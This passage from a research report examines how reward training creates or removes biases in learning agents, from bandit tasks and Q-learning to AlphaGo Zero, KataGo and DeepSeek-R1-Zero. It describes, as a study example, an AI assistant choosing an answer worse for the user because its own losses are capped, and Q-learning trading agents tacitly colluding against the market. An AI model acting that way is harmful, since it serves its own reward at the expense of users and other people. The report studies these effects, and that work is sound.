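Optimism improved the agents' choices but not the accuracy of their estimates. By the formula, an agent with k = 4 that keeps pressing the 75 per cent button values it at about 0.85, although its true average payoff is 0.5. Selection depended only on choosing the better button, so this overestimate did not put the agent at a disadvantage.

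The advantage also depends on the simple learning rule. An agent that counted every win and loss in a stable task could resist a run of bad luck without treating good and bad results differently. Optimism may therefore compensate for a crude memory, much as resource rationality would predict. Hoxha and colleagues also cite a separate study in which optimism developed without simulated evolution, in a neural network trained by reward across many stable bandit tasks.

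### When a loss ends the game

An agent's best attitude to risk can change even if its goal stays the same. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents that must stop when they run out of resources. In one example, a player starts with $1 and chooses each round between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. A player who runs out of money must stop but doesn't have to repay any debt.

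The gold coin pays nothing on average, but it is the better choice when the player has $1 and one round remains. Silver would leave the player with $2, while gold would leave $11 half the time and nothing the other half, or $5.50 on average. The player has only $1 to lose, so most of the possible $10 loss falls on someone else. With three rounds left, starting with gold is still slightly better, at $6.88 on average against $6.50.

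With ten rounds left, going broke is much worse because the player also loses all later earnings. Taking silver every time guarantees $11, while starting with gold and then taking silver averages only $10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. An agent with enough money in reserve picks the action with the highest average reward, but one with little in reserve tends to play safe when a lot of time is left and to gamble near the end.

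The player's caution and recklessness need not be errors. Both follow from the rules of the game, and the player maximises its expected money throughout. A tester who judged each coin toss separately would record a bias towards risk in the short game, but a player who avoided the gold coin there would earn less.

But someone else may bear the losses. In another example, an AI assistant scores points for satisfying a user, who leaves when the score reaches zero. A moderate answer gains 10 points with 90 per cent probability and otherwise loses 20. A very detailed answer gains 10 points with 95 per cent probability and otherwise loses 100. The moderate answer is better on average, by 7 points to 4.5. But if the assistant has 10 points and one turn left, it can lose only 10 points either way. Its average gain is then 8 points for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it chooses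 the detailed answer even though that is worse for the user.

Raising the penalty from 100 points to 1,000 would change nothing, because the assistant still wouldn't lose more than 10. The designer would have to make a safer action, such as asking the user for more detail, more rewarding. A longer planning horizon can also help, because an assistant with more turns ahead has more to lose if the user leaves.

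Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold when told to take as much time as they needed and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two models chose silver, and all five chose silver in the ten-round game. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as a qualitative check, and it is weak evidence because a model can choose correctly for partly wrong reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in the ten-round game, where its written working valued the gold coin at zero in the last round and ignored the limit on losses that had made gold attractive in the shorter game.

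### The hot stove effect

A learner can acquire a bias against risk because its choices determine what it sees. Jerker Denrell and James March described this in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on any stove lid again, even a cold one.

Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0, and a risky option gives 3 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1. A learner tries the risky option first and sticks with it unless the average of its results falls below 0. Half of all learners get −1 on the first try and switch to the safe option. Since the safe option gives them no information about the risky one, they never find out that the risky one is better on average.

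The learners that win the first time start with an estimate of 3, which is too high, but they keep playing and their estimates improve. A few still leave after a bad enough run of losses. In total, about 54 per cent of learners end up permanently with the worse option. The rule doesn't penalise risk, but learners stop playing when their estimates fall too low, so those estimates are never corrected.

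More training of the same kind cannot fix this, because the learner has stopped collecting the evidence it needs. If it explored by trying the risky option at random on 5 per cent of turns, it would get about 50 more results in 1,000 turns, usually enough to correct its estimate. But exploration wastes turns if the risky option really is worse, and a learner with only two or three turns left may do better to accept its first impression.

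Optimistic updating also protects somewhat, because an early loss lowers the estimate less. Language models that settle early on one button, as the Gemma 2 models did, can fall into the same trap.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

The opposite error, valuing options too highly, can arise when a learner uses its own estimates as training targets. Q-learning, a widely used method, estimates the total future reward from each action in each situation. After an action, it moves the estimate towards the reward received plus the highest estimate for any action available next. Hado van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* (2010) that using this highest estimate causes systematic overestimation.

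Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and the learner's estimate of each has random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest usually has a positive error. The expected value of the highest estimate is about 1.5 with ten options, 0.6 with two and 2.5 with a hundred. Q-learning includes this inflated figure in its estimate for the previous action, so the error can spread backwards through a chain of decisions.

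Overestimation doesn't change an agent's choices if it raises every estimate by the same amount, because their order stays the same. It does harm when it makes an action that leads to many uncertain options look better than one that leads to a single well-known result. In van Hasselt's roulette simulation, where the gambler could either bet or leave the table, Q-learning assigned high values to bets that lose money on average.

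Van Hasselt's remedy is to learn two sets of estimates from separate experience. The agent uses one set to pick the option with the highest estimate and the other to estimate that option's value. In the example with ten worthless options, the errors in the second set don't depend on which option the agent picked, so the estimated value of that option is correct on average, at 0.

This double estimator can be too low when the options differ. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 0, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 1.20. In the first set of estimates, the wrong option has the higher estimate 24 per cent of the time, so the double estimator averages 0.76. In this case it replaces an overestimate of 0.20 with an underestimate of 0.24.

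In problems small enough for a table to hold all the estimates, the errors shrink and the overestimation fades if the agent gets enough experience in every situation and its learning rates decrease suitably. This is not guaranteed with neural networks. Many current methods train two value networks and use the lower estimate, but severe overestimation can still occur. This overestimation is also important for another apparent bias.

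### The primacy bias

Psychologists have found that people often base their views on the first facts they see and pay less attention to later ones. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported something similar in neural networks trained by reward. Their agents fitted early experience so closely that they couldn't make good use of later experience.

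Many of these agents store their experiences and train repeatedly on random samples of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this gives early experiences extra weight. Over a million steps, an agent that stores one experience and draws one at random at each step will draw the 1,000th experience about seven times on average, but the 500,000th about 0.7 times.

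To show how serious the effect could be, Nikishin and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. In an extreme case, one agent collected 100 data points and updated its networks on them 100,000 times before normal training resumed. It still had not recovered after nearly a million new steps. An agent that made nine updates per step had a milder version of the problem. A new agent with untrained networks learned quickly when given that agent's stored experiences, so the data was good enough, but the agent that collected it had been unable to learn from it.

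The remedy was to periodically reset part of the network to random values while keeping the stored experience. Performance fell after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps, and on some tasks it passed its previous level. On simulated robot tasks, the average score rose from 501 to 656 for one method and from 569 to 762 for another, which learned from images. These averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of results. Resetting did not help on some tasks, including one in which a simulated cheetah already ran well.

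These results show that something in the trained network prevented it from learning, but they don't establish that it had fitted its early data too closely. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the extreme experiment on a simpler task, with 1,000 data points and up to 100,000 updates. The agents' value estimates grew far too large, even for situations in the training data, which a network that had merely overfitted should have got right. Some agents eventually recovered, but only after a long time.

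Hussing and colleagues traced the problem to inflated values for actions the agent had not tried, which the training method then amplified. Using the lower of two value estimates did not prevent this, but rescaling the output of the value network's feature layers to a fixed length did, and the agent then began to learn immediately after the 100,000 early updates. They also found that values could diverge at any time during normal training with many updates per step, not only near the start. Some cases of "primacy bias" may therefore have little to do with early experience.

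According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), other recent work also puts less emphasis on early overfitting and more on measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding or weights that grow too large. *AltNet* (2025) says the precise reason networks lose their ability to learn is still unknown.

Resets don't always remove the bias either. In a small experiment in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025), resetting alone was not enough, and resetting more often could make the bias worse. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) suggests temporarily increasing the effective learning rate instead. This reduces the influence of early data, but the rate must come down again for the network to make fine adjustments.

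Random noise could make the problem worse. Errors that average zero should cancel out over a long training run, but only if the agent gives early and late experience equal weight. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to three simulated robot tasks. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their overall advantage grew with the noise in the agent's observations. But in the most difficult settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than the gradual loss of the ability to learn. On easier tasks, noise sometimes helped the network keep that ability.

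The idea may also apply to language models, for which pretraining is the early experience. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) first tests it on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers pretrained the network on a set in which some digits were much more common than others, then rewarded it for correct answers. The more uneven the pretraining set, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to features that the network learned in pretraining and barely changed afterwards. A simpler explanation for part of the delay could be that the network seldom guessed the rare digits, so it had few chances to earn reward for them.

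Nguyen and colleagues then trained a language model with three billion parameters on mathematics problems. Reward improved its results on easy problems much more than on hard ones. Training only on hard problems eventually helped it solve some that it had never solved, but it also began to lose the ability to solve easier ones. Removing a bias towards early experience can therefore weaken a model's skills, because it learned much of what it does well from that experience.

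### Biases in trading agents

In markets, a bias that loses money for one agent may be profitable when its competitors share it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several traders used Q-learning to decide how heavily to trade on private information about an asset. The traders did not communicate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitive traders would and made higher profits as a result.

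When the market had little noise, the traders did this by learning to respond to prices in a way that punished aggressive trading. When there was more noise, a learning bias produced a similar result. If bad luck made an aggressive strategy look unprofitable, the traders dropped it and gathered no further evidence about it. If the strategy had good luck, they kept using it and eventually corrected their estimate. This asymmetry, known as the hot stove effect, pushed all the traders towards caution.

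For example, suppose two traders each earn 10 if both place small orders and 8 if both place large ones. If only one places a large order, that trader earns 12 and the other earns 6. Each earns more by placing a large order, whatever the other does, so competition would leave them with 8 each. But if an early loss puts both off large orders, they earn 10 each. This shared mistake benefits both traders at the expense of the rest of the market, and prices reflect less of what the traders know.

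Researchers can also build biases into a trading agent directly. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (He, 2026) tested whether this might improve risk-adjusted returns. For loss aversion, the agent's reward function multiplied every loss by a number between 1 and 3. For overconfidence, the agent explored less after a run of good results.

Multiplying losses changes the agent's goal. A trade with an equal chance of gaining 3 or losing 2 makes 0.5 on average. If losses count double, the trade's average reward is −0.5, and a perfectly trained agent will turn it down. More training would only make an agent refuse such profitable trades more consistently.

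The biased agents did not do better. Moderate loss aversion gave no consistent improvement, and multipliers of 2.5 and 3 gave lower returns. But the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit, because no strategy had an expected profit on its 200 artificial prices, which moved up or down at random with no trend. Agents that already held some of the asset did much better than those that started with none, but this could simply be because the price happened to rise. There is also no separate result for overconfidence. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether these biases would help or hurt a trader in a market with patterns to learn.

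### Separating a useful bias from a learning error

The most direct test is to remove the bias, leave the environment unchanged and measure the change in reward. Resetting networks raised scores on the same robot tasks, so whatever the resets removed had been an error even by the standard used in training. In the evolutionary simulations, agents with equal learning rates lost to optimists, so optimism suited that environment. In the trading example, correcting one trader raises its profit, but correcting both lowers the profits of both.

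A bias that suits one environment can be harmful in another. Consider an agent that weights good surprises four times as heavily as bad ones. By the formula for average estimates, the gap between its estimates for the two buttons is 1.31 in the poor environment but only 0.44 in the rich one, less than half an unbiased agent's gap.

Training in more varied environments doesn't necessarily solve this. Hoxha and colleagues also evolved agents across nine changing environments at once. Optimistic agents won overall, although pessimistic agents had won every run in the three environments where the buttons swapped most often. Each agent had only one pair of learning rates, so it couldn't be optimistic in some environments and pessimistic in others. The learning rates that evolved suited the majority of environments, where the buttons swapped rarely or moderately often.

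This result counts against the strong form of the claim, that enough optimisation yields an unbiased system. The evolutionary search kept optimism because it improved performance, so there is no reason to think a longer search would have removed it. The result is consistent with the middle form, which predicts only that training will remove biases that lower reward. The hot stove effect is harder to reconcile with the middle form, because it lowers reward and can last forever if the agent stops exploring.

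These simulations don't show how often large models develop such biases. An agent with five adjustable numbers may need a fixed bias because it can't tell one environment from another, but a language model can use the wording of a task to recognise its environment, and could learn to be cautious in one and bold in another. All 100 runs produced optimism, so the result is reliable in one simulated task, but they don't show how common such tasks are in the training of large models.

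The learning rules differ too. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group rather than training on the highest of several estimates of future reward, so it avoids Q-learning's kind of overestimation. It also normally trains on recent answers rather than on a store that grows from the start of training, which removes one cause of the primacy bias.

A bias found in a small network could be much weaker in a large one, even if both learn by the same rule. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), which tested networks with up to about a billion parameters, those trained on different kinds of data one after another had lasting trouble learning the later kinds, but larger networks were less affected. The paper's analysis of small networks suggests that those with spare capacity can work around the parts already used for early data.

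## Game-playing systems trained without human examples

The strongest evidence for the claim comes from board games, where large networks have become far better than any person by learning from reward alone. The main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that David Silver's team at DeepMind announced in 2017. Silver bases much of his later argument on it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Early versions of the Go program AlphaGo learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play, in which a program plays against itself. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero learned using only self-play, without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that for some problems human knowledge may be too expensive,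 too unreliable or unavailable.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives each move a probability and estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The network's numbers start out random, so its first games are nonsense. Training then repeats a loop:

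1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The network guides the simulations and evaluates the positions they reach.
2. The program plays a move that the simulations favoured. It does this for both sides until the game ends, and the rules decide the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to those from the search, and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
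4. Every 1,000 training steps, the updated network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it takes over the job of generating games.

Each simulation chooses the move with the highest score at every turn, where:

score = average value so far + c × network's probability × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a probability of 60 per cent, 90 visits and an average value of 0.10, so it scores about 0.17. Move B has a probability of 5 per cent, one visit and an average value of 0.05, but it scores 0.30. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B keeps leading to good positions, the search will visit it more often. In the first 30 moves of a game, the training target for each move is its share of the visits. If B gets 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, training pushes its probability from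 5 per cent towards 75 per cent.

This search partly solves the problem that a system can't learn from answers it never tries. GRPO can reinforce only the answers a language model writes, but AlphaGo Zero can examine a move before playing it. AlphaGo Zero also gives random noise a 25 per cent weight in the probabilities for the next move, so that every move has some chance of being tried.

The formula also shows how human habits could limit a program that starts from human games. If people almost never play a move, and the network gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, the second part of its score can't exceed 0.004 in 1,600 simulations with c at 1. The search won't try the move unless the alternatives look bad. But a program that starts from human games can still depart from human play. AlphaGo started that way, and its now famous 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised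 the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

### Predicting people and beating them

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on games from KGS, an online Go server. They tested both networks on a separate collection of professional games.

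| Test | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for 3 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. A larger self-play network trained for 40 days predicted 51.3 per cent of professional moves, still fewer than the human-trained network. Self-play was better at predicting winners according to the paper's results table, which this report uses, although the paper's text gives the advantage to the human-trained network.

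Silver and colleagues infer that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play. Its comparison with a network trained on human data shows at least that matching human play and winning are separate goals. It doesn't show that human data does lasting harm, because the human-trained network was not trained further through reward.

Matches against earlier versions come closer to testing that. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, after 40 days and 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master used the same learning and search methods but started from human games. It also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain its defeat. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, so starting from human games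 hadn't kept it at a human level.

Reward also removed a bad habit during AlphaGo Zero's training. After three hours, it focused greedily on capturing stones, much as human beginners do. It can't have copied this from people, because its training included no human games. After 70 hours, it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. The middle form of the claim predicts this change for a habit that loses games. Other weaknesses lasted longer than they do in people. Beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

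The program also rediscovered standard human openings. Silver and colleagues list five joseki, corner sequences common in professional play, that appeared during training, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. After 47 hours of training, the corner sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also commonly play. The program later replaced it with a variation that professionals hadn't known.

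AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), applied the same approach to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It too had never seen a human game, but in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong matches between human chess concepts and the patterns inside its network. So a common human idea isn't a bias merely because people hold it. Much of what people believe about these games is true, and a system with no access to human opinion learns it too.

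### What people had missed

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that after losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, said computers "tell us that humans are completely wrong". If play by programs like these contains knowledge that people have missed, people should be able to learn it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero by comparing the line of play it chose with worse lines it had considered, and finding a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two. They kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if an earlier, weaker version of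 AlphaZero improved after training on examples of it, and as new if it could be reconstructed more accurately using patterns from AlphaZero's games than patterns from human games.

In one example, AlphaZero withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board when most players would have kept attacking a weakened king. Withdrawing was the only way to keep its advantage. In another, it prepared to give up its queen for two less valuable pieces to gain a long-term advantage.

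Each grandmaster attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 after. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

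Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Even then, the gain would still be unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games, and it counted an answer as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero preferred. The lesson may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general.

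Evidence from Go covers far more people. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They generated 58 billion alternative game patterns. Using a superhuman program, they compared the win rates after each human move and after the program's choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

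*Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of Go moves was fairly stable until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. The timing alone doesn't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but the review also describes a study that compared Korean professionals who had access to an open-source program with players serving in the army, who didn't. Only those with access improved significantly.

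Players may have learned better principles or simply memorised the program's moves. Either would raise their scores, because a program judged their play. The method also can't detect errors that the players and the program share, and self-play programs do make serious errors.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

KataGo is a Go program that also learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and several colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in any ordinary sense. It won mainly by letting KataGo surround one of its groups with a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, used the same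 method without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot.

A system can be far better than people in the situations it usually meets and worse than an amateur in situations it almost never meets, with little effect on its average reward. Suppose a ring of this kind decides one self-play game in ten million. A run of 4.9 million games, like AlphaGo Zero's first, would have only a 39 per cent chance of including one. The error would lose only one game in ten million on average, so training would do almost nothing to correct it. But an opponent who can bring about the position at will can use the same error to win nearly every game.

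Self-play makes the problem worse because both players use the same network. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. Random exploration is unlikely to expose the mistake, because the attack takes a long series of moves that the network rates as pointless. If each of ten such moves had a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, the whole series would come up about once in ten trillion attempts.

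*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences. The first added positions from the known attack to KataGo's training. The second alternated between training KataGo against an attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Some defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were again versions of the ring.

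Such a weakness should be easy to fix in Go. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out that the game has no fundamental trade-off between playing well on average and playing well against an attacker, since a perfect player would do both. A defender of the strong form could therefore blame the weakness on too little optimisation, although more games of the usual kind would do almost nothing to correct the error. Even training aimed directly at it didn't carry over to new versions of the attack.

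KataGo's mistake is also systematic, since it consistently overrates the safety of rings. Like the valuation program that added money for every letter in the street name, KataGo has a bias that humans don't share.

### When people are part of the game

The two players in Go have exactly opposite interests. In such a game, a perfect strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and an opponent's mistakes can only improve that result. A program therefore doesn't need a model of how people think to play Go well. In cooperative tasks, however, the best action depends on the partner's habits.

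Suppose two cooks share a ring-shaped kitchen. They serve 10 soups if they walk round it in the same direction, and 2 if they walk in opposite directions and keep bumping into each other. A program that practises with a copy of itself could settle on either direction and serve 10. If it settles on anticlockwise and its human partner walks clockwise 80 per cent of the time, it will average 3.6 soups, while a program that walks clockwise will average 8.4. Even if two anticlockwise cooks could serve 12 soups, the anticlockwise program would average 4 with this partner.

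Carroll et al. (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested how well programs trained by self-play cooperate with people in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game. The programs did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than programs that had trained with that model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The programs that had trained with the human model did better because they adapted to their partners.

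Ignoring a human habit can lower a team's score even when the habit is inefficient by the rules of the game. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), one partner disliked onions and picked up only tomatoes, even though onion soup was the better strategy. A program trained with a varied pool of other programs added onions anyway, which produced mixed soups that matched no order and earned no points.

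A program can learn to handle many different conventions instead of copying one fixed human style. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained such a program, called CoMeDi, and tested it with 25 people in a ring-shaped *Overcooked* kitchen. Of the four programs tested, only CoMeDi scored higher on average than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25. The evidence is modest, with a p-value of 0.045 in a single kitchen.

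In Diplomacy, seven players compete by moving armies and fleets around a map of Europe at the same time, and they usually need allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version they can't send messages, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves. Researchers had already trained a program for the full game without human data, but its strategy was incompatible with those of programs that had started from human play.

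Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, instead rewarded their program, Diplodocus, for winning and penalised it for moving away from a policy that imitated people. The penalty is like the one that keeps a language model close to its reference model, except that here keeping some human habits is useful in itself. Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength.

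In games like these, a program that follows an inefficient human convention can earn more reward than one that rejects it. This is consistent with the middle form of the claim, because dropping the convention would lower the reward. Applying the strong form requires specifying whose behaviour sets the standard. The convention could count as a human bias, or the program could be judged only by how well it responds to the people it plays with.

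### Why board games suit the claim

Go and chess are unusually well suited to removing errors through reward. Their rules are exact, so a program can simulate the consequences of a move perfectly before making it, which a doctor or an investor cannot do. The reward is also the goal itself, since players want to win and the rules determine the winner without relying on anyone's opinion. By contrast, a higher share price or a satisfied customer is only a sign that a decision may have been good.

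Computers can also play games very quickly. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Few important human decisions can be repeated on that scale, and many don't produce a clear result for years.

AlphaGo Zero still needed some built-in knowledge. Silver and colleagues list the rules, the scoring system, the grid layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. This is very little knowledge, all of it correct, whereas language models start with much more. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers rewarded it for correct answers without first showing it worked examples, began with a network pretrained on human text.

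### Bias or skill?

None of these studies tested for anchoring, framing or sunk cost. They show programs choosing better moves than people, but a person can miss a good move for reasons other than cognitive bias, such as not looking far enough ahead.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's advantage comes from search, which lets it calculate ahead far more than a person can. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when the network played the move it rated most likely. The best human players reach almost 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. If the two scales are comparable, the network alone would lose to top professionals, so AlphaGo Zero needs search to play at a superhuman level.

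Human rules of thumb are a better candidate for bias. Chess players learn to develop their pieces, control the centre and avoid giving up a queen for less valuable pieces. These rules save effort and are usually right, so following them may be the best policy for someone who can calculate only a few lines of play. But they produce errors in a consistent direction, such as overlooking strong queen sacrifices. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) treat such opening principles as biases in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the grandmaster study. They also point out that people and AlphaZero differ in their objectives, time and computing power.

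The grandmasters' improvement helps to distinguish between the two explanations. A short lesson can't have made world champions much better at calculating, so they must already have been able to solve some of the puzzles they had missed. If the gain was real, the lesson probably changed which moves they thought worth examining. It may only have primed them to look for strange moves, without teaching them specific concepts, but that would also fit a bias towards natural-looking moves.

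In Go, a player who has used many stones to defend a group may keep defending it after it is no longer worth saving. A simple, direct test for this sunk cost bias would compare a system's moves in pairs of identical board positions, one reached after a long defence and the other through a different order of moves. Apart from Go's ban on repeating positions, the history shouldn't affect the best move. AlphaGo Zero's network receives the last eight board positions as input, so the history could affect its move. Training would probably remove this effect wherever it lost games.

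## Whether reward training takes language models beyond human text

AlphaGo Zero could start by playing at random because even random play ends in a win for one side. A language model that wrote at random would almost never produce a correct solution, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Developers therefore use reward training on models that have already learned from human writing. The closest equivalent to AlphaGo Zero is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason without showing it any human solutions.

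### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, and *Nature* published a version of the paper later that year. The model received questions in mathematics, coding and logic, with an instruction to write out its reasoning before its final answer. A program gave 1 point if the final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise, or, for coding questions, ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model also earned reward for keeping to the required format, but the reward placed no other conditions on the reasoning.

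At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the answers to each question with one another. Over 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. DeepSeek used a weak penalty for straying from the reference model and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Replacing it matters for biases that lower reward only slightly. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.1 and b = 0.5, training with a fixed reference model reduced a habit only from 90 to 88 per cent. On DeepSeek's schedule, the reference model would change 26 times over the run, and if training reached the optimum before each change, the habit would fall to about 5 per cent, while a habit that did not lower reward at all would stay at 90 per cent.

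On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking its most common answer over several attempts raised this to 86.7 per cent. Both scores are well above the average for human contestants, but not necessarily above the best contestants' scores. On the hardest problems in another mathematics test, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

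The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became frequent only after step 8,000. At about that point, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and both accuracy and length jumped. Some of the late improvement may therefore have come from the higher length limit.

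Guo and colleagues left out human solutions mainly because a model that imitates people can't easily find better ways of reasoning than theirs, and because human solutions often omit the steps in which the writer checks the work or changes course. A textbook proof, for example, seldom includes the author's false starts. They also write that reliance on human reasoning examples "introduces cognitive biases", which is a brief version of Silver and Sutton's claim. But Guo and colleagues report R1-Zero's results on tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and following instructions, none of which measures anchoring or framing.

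R1-Zero also had human influence from the start. Its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues credit this material with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. On a problem that the model solves 15.6 per cent of the time, 93 per cent of groups of 16 answers contain at least one success, so GRPO usually has a correct answer to reinforce from the first step.

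### Why DeepSeek brought human examples back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the model's successor, R1, DeepSeek collected a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. R1-Zero wrote the original solutions, people rewrote some of them to sound more natural, and another DeepSeek model rewrote the rest in the same style for people to check.

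Guo and colleagues describe the motive for first-person reasoning as mainly commercial, because users find it more engaging. They acknowledge that this style may make users trust the model more than they should. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for staying in one language, although in a smaller experiment this seemed to reduce performance slightly. Later training stages added about 800,000 examples and a reward based on predicted preferences.

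| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after the first conversational examples | Final R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Competitive programming (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

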